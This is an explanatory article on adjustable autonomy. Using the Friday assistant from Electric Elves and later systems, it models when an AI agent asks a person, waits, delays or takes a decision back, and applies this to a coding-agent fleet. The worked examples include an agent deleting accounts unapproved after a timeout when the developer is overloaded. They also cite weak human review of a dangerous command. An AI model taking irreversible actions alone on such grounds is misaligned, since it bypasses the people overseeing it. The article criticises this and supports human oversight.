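With these numbers, waiting indefinitely is no better than never asking. Having a time limit matters much more than its exact length, since any limit from 10 to 40 minutes loses less than 0.4 points.

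Suppose the developer is overloaded and the response rate drops to 0.0125 per minute, an average wait of 80 minutes. The expected gain from another minute falls to 0.05, so the limit falls to five minutes. The developer answers only 6% of questions in that time, and the agent settles the other 94% alone. A busier developer therefore means more unsupervised action. In the queue described earlier, with three-minute answers, a rise from 17 requests an hour to a little over 19 is enough to produce this change.

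An agent that keeps the old limit of 20 minutes does even worse. It still decides alone 78% of the time, and the expected value is 5.19, less than if it had never asked. A fleet with fixed time limits would need to shorten them or ask fewer questions as the developer's queue grows. Asking fewer questions is better because the remaining questions also get answered sooner.

If half of deletions like the script's are worth 10 points and the other half do 110 points of damage, the agent's decision is worth −50. The expected gain from another minute is 0.05 × 60 = 3, and the limit is 300 minutes, by which time a developer who takes 20 minutes on average has almost certainly answered. But if the developer is overloaded, the limit drops to 75 minutes, and the agent would run the script unapproved in 39% of cases. No sensible designer wants that, but the formula allows it because it includes only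 two outcomes, a person's decision or the deletion, and assumes that leaving the accounts alone does more and more harm.

### When the agent should never take the decision back

The result is different if the penalty for waiting rises steadily. Suppose it rises by 0.1 points a minute, with the other numbers as in the first example. Waiting one more minute is worth 0.2 points, which is more than the added penalty, so the agent should wait. This is still true after an hour, because the response rate is constant and an answer is as likely in the next minute as it was in the first. If the penalty rose by 0.3 points a minute, the agent shouldn't ask at all.

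Scerri and colleagues prove this in general. When the response rate is constant and the loss from waiting doesn't accelerate, an agent that has rightly handed over a decision should never take it back, even if the total loss may be large. So a product should use a timer to take decisions back only if each extra minute of waiting adds more loss than the last, or if an answer becomes less likely as time passes.

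For a developer, the second reason is often the stronger. In the earlier example of 100 requests, the developer answered 70 within ten minutes and 14 of the remaining 30 over the next 50 minutes. About 12% of the open requests got an answer each minute at first, but only about 1.3% did after ten minutes. If each minute of waiting loses 0.1 points and the developer's answer is worth 4 points more than a guess, waiting is worthwhile only while more than 2.5% of open requests get an answer each minute. The agent should therefore take the decision back after ten minutes, even though the loss per minute never increases.

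### Buying time

A *D* action helps when the wait cost has become high but an answer may still come. In the example with the 20-minute limit, suppose the developer hasn't answered by minute 20. The checkout agent could tell the invoice agent to work on something else for a while, which sets the wait cost back by 15 minutes. Another minute of waiting then adds 0.05 to that cost instead of 0.2, and the checkout agent can reasonably wait until minute 35. The extra time is worth 0.89 points, so the checkout agent should do this if rearranging the invoice agent's work loses fewer points than that.

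Scerri and colleagues find that extra time is most valuable when the response rate is neither very high nor very low. A person who answers quickly doesn't need the extra time, and one who hardly ever answers won't use it. They also prove that any number of delays is optimal for some combination of response rate, harm from waiting and decision quality.

### How Friday chose a sequence

A fixed sequence works only if conditions stay the same. Friday's user might be at a desk at 2:50 and in a car at 2:55, which raises the average response time from five minutes to an hour. With the illustrative numbers above, the limit would fall from 80 minutes to under seven minutes.

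Scerri and colleagues therefore replaced the decision trees with a *Markov decision process*, a model of step-by-step choices in which what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken. For a meeting, the state records the time, the user's location, any earlier delays, who controls the decision, and whether anyone has answered. Friday can ask the user, wait, delay or cancel the meeting, or announce whether the user will attend. Each meeting has about 2,800 states, mostly because the model divides time finely.

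In the model, Friday gains points when the user answers and when the meeting succeeds. It loses points for changing the schedule, keeping other people waiting, and contacting the user, and it loses more for a message to a phone than for a box on a screen. Standard software then estimates the value of each state from the states that can follow it, and repeats this until the estimates settle. This produces a table of the best action for every state. In one table, Friday first asks, then waits, and delays the meeting by 15 minutes if the user still hasn't answered and isn't on the way.

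This arrangement directly addresses the earlier failures. A mistaken cancellation now carries a heavy penalty, so Friday asks before cancelling. The penalty for delaying a meeting grows with each delay, which in effect rules out a fourth.

Users could also impose their own rules. Some prohibited any move to lunchtime, and others required Friday to ask them in particular situations. Combining ten rules from different users excluded 1,180 of 2,760 states and cut the time needed to calculate a policy by 28%. The rules gave users a guarantee that didn't depend on anyone's estimates, but the model was still needed for the many choices that remained.

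In the model, Friday asked the user most often when delaying a meeting would be moderately disruptive, a pattern that Scerri and colleagues say nobody had reported before. Friday could order a delay without asking if it would cause little disruption, and could safely decide against one that would cause a lot, so the user's opinion was worth an interruption only in the cases between.

### Seven months of meetings

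Ten people in the research group used the system heavily between June and December 2000. Their assistants ran day and night and monitored nearly 700 meetings, with fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually ordered at least half of the delays by itself.

After the change, Friday never repeated the four failures of the first version. Its remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. People sent very few emails about late meetings, and they ordered lunch through Friday so often that the owner of a local sandwich shop wondered about marketing to computers. However, some users started arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting.

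This is good evidence that people could tolerate the system for months, but weaker evidence that it chose the best sequences. All three authors were users, there was no comparison group, and nobody measured how often a different choice would have been better.

Scerri and colleagues did compare Friday's choices with the values that their simpler formula predicts. They used cases where the user stayed in one place:

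| Meeting and user's location | Decide alone | Ask, then decide | Ask, delay, then decide | What Friday did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 | Delay twice, ask, delay, decide |
| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 | Delay twice, ask, decide |
| Small, at the meeting place | 14.8 | 39.2 | 39.1 | Ask, decide |
| Large, in the office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 | Delay twice, ask, decide |
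| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 | Delay twice, ask, decide |
| Large, at the meeting place | 14.5 | 25.1 | 23.5 | Ask, decide |

Apart from the delays at the start, which the formula leaves out, Friday always took the most valuable option or one tied for it. The two models are therefore consistent, but both rest on the same researchers' estimates, so the match doesn't show that either is right about meetings.

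Asking and then waiting indefinitely was far worse, with values from −277 down to about −2 × 10¹⁷. The figures are this extreme because the model assumes that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially. The more believable result is that most of the benefit comes from being able to take the decision back. Adding a delay after asking improved the value in only one of the six cases, by 0.15 points.

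The group also used Friday to auction presentation slots, where it had to decide when to stop waiting for bids. Friday settled five of seven auctions, and a person stepped in for the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. People bid in much the same pattern each time, so Scerri and colleagues found they could replace the whole model with three lines of code for "wait, then decide". In three recorded auctions, the short program closed the bidding within hours of when the full model had. A team whose developer keeps regular hours may likewise need only a fixed sequence.

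To see whether long sequences help elsewhere, the researchers generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. The best strategy passed the decision on more than once in 70% of cases. When the penalty for waiting rose slowly, the best plan was usually to hand the decision to the best decision-maker and wait. When it rose quickly, the agent gave that person a brief chance to decide, then made the decision itself. Long sequences were best when the penalty rose at a moderate rate. The 70% figure is probably too high for a coding fleet, because the penalty accelerated in every case, which is when taking a decision back helps.

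### When people and agents disagree

Friday's model assumes that a user who answers is right. It also divides time into steps, so Friday can change its decision only at the end of a step, and shorter steps mean more states to calculate. RIAACT (Resolving Inconsistencies in Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time), the later system by Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, addresses both limitations. An agent can interrupt an action at any moment, and its plan allows for a possible disagreement with the person and the time needed to resolve it.

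Whether a disagreement is worth settling depends on how late it is. Suppose the developer chooses a discount rule that conflicts with the shop's published terms. There is a 30% chance that the developer is mistaken, a mistake would do 20 points of damage, and ten minutes of discussion would settle the question. The discussion would therefore prevent an expected 6 points of damage. Under the earlier example's penalty for waiting, the delay loses 1.5 points if the discussion starts at minute 10 and 6.5 points if it starts at minute 60. The agent should therefore object in the first case and follow the instruction in the second, unless the action is irreversible.

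The case for planning around disagreement came from a simulator for training fire commanders, where human advice sometimes made the team perform worse. In *The DEFACTO System* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005), one person directs a team of simulated fire engines after an airliner crashes into a city. Several buildings are burning, the fires spread, and the aim is to save as many buildings as possible. Each strategy applies to the whole team, so the engines can jointly decide to involve the commander less, or in extreme cases not at all.

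In preliminary experiments, adding engines improved the results of teams that worked without a person, but under the same conditions it sometimes worsened the results of teams with a commander. A likely explanation is that each additional engine brings more decisions to the same person, who then answers later or with less thought. If so, adding AI agents without changing the escalation policy could reduce the amount of work a fleet finishes.

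### A sequence for the developer's fleet

A coding agent can seek answers from more sources than Friday could. It can usually search the project in seconds, and an automated reviewer can answer a permission request almost as fast. The agent should normally try both before asking a person, because they add almost no delay.

For the two questions from the shop, the sequence might look like this:

| Step | Discount rule | Inactive accounts |
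|---|---|---|
| Search | Read the test files and the shop's terms | Look for a backup and a written instruction |
| Automated reviewer | Skip it, since it doesn't know the rule | It may block the script but not approve it |
| Developer | Ask, and give the invoice agent other work | Ask, and send a reminder the next morning |
| Second person | Ask a colleague after 10 minutes | Ask whoever is in charge of customer data |
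| Last step | After 50 minutes, put the likelier rule in a setting and mark it as a guess | Lock the accounts or leave them alone |

The times for the discount rule come from the same illustrative numbers. Suppose the colleague's answer is worth 9 points and takes ten minutes on average, and interrupting the colleague subtracts 1 point. Scerri and colleagues consider only one decision-maker at a time, but software can easily leave the first question open while it asks someone else. With both questions open, the expected gain from another minute is 0.05 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.5, so the agent should wait until minute 50.

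| Sequence | Expected value | Chance that the agent guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at once | 6.00 | 100% |
| Ask the developer, guess after 20 minutes | 7.47 | 37% |
| Ask both at once, guess after 50 minutes | 7.89 | Under 0.1% |
| Ask the developer, add the colleague after 10 minutes, guess after 50 | 7.96 | About 0.2% |

With a second person to ask, the agent almost never has to guess. Asking both people at once is nearly as good as asking them in turn, but it interrupts the colleague every time instead of 61% of the time. If the penalty for interrupting the colleague were 2 points, the agent would do better to ask only the developer.

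For the accounts, the last step matters more than the timing. Scerri and colleagues left reversible actions to future work, but their formula works well for them. The agent's quality in the formula should be that of its best fallback, which need not be deletion. If locking the accounts is worth 5 points, the limit is 25 minutes with a normal developer and about six with an overloaded one. With the shorter limit, the agent locks more accounts before an overloaded developer returns, but it doesn't delete more.

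The 2002 model, however, covers only a single, isolated decision. Scerri and colleagues warn that giving a user many decisions at once makes a prompt answer to any of them less likely. If twenty agents each assume a 20-minute response and all ask together, their estimates will be too low. The software that manages the queue should therefore estimate the response time from the current backlog and give each agent that estimate before it asks.

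The agents also need to know one another's plans. If the invoice agent is about to ask for the discount rule, the checkout agent can wait for that answer. Scerri and colleagues describe the same situation with meetings, where one assistant could avoid disturbing its user if another was about to request a delay.

### Which numbers a team can measure

Response times are the easiest input to measure, because the software already records when it sent each request and when the answer came. A team should keep separate times for working hours, evenings and different channels. It also has to count requests that nobody answered, or the average will look too short. Collecting this data can reduce privacy. Electric Elves tracked its users' locations and published them on a web page, which made users feel they had less privacy. Similarly, an employer can see from a log of response times when the developer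 is away from the desk.

Teams can partly measure decision quality by having the agent record its own guess, hidden from the developer, before each clarification question. If 60 of 100 guesses match the developer's answers, the agent is right about 60% of the time, give or take ten percentage points. This treats the developer's answer as correct, which is reasonable for the discount rule but not for permission requests. In Anthropic's study, even testers who saw the dangerous command early stopped it only about 17% of the time. If a developer's careless review achieves only 17% of the possible 60-point gain on the deletion script, the limit on waiting for it falls from 300 minutes to 51.

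Logs can also show how long other agents sat idle waiting for an answer, if the software records which agents depend on which answers. The team would still have to guess how much an idle hour matters compared with a wrong discount. Scerri and colleagues set such weights by hand. Small changes around their chosen values barely changed Friday's behaviour, but in other ranges the policy changed sharply, especially when they varied the value they gave a meeting held without the user.

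The damage from a rare disaster is the hardest number to estimate, and errors in it do the most harm. In the illustrative example, suppose waiting is really twice as harmful as the team thinks. The agent then waits 20 minutes when it should wait ten, and loses 0.44 points. If the team instead thinks the agent's decision is worth 6 when it is really worth −50, the agent again acts after 20 minutes, and the expected value is −13 instead of 6. The team can prevent this without a better estimate by forbidding the agent to take that action alone, as some Electric Elves users did.
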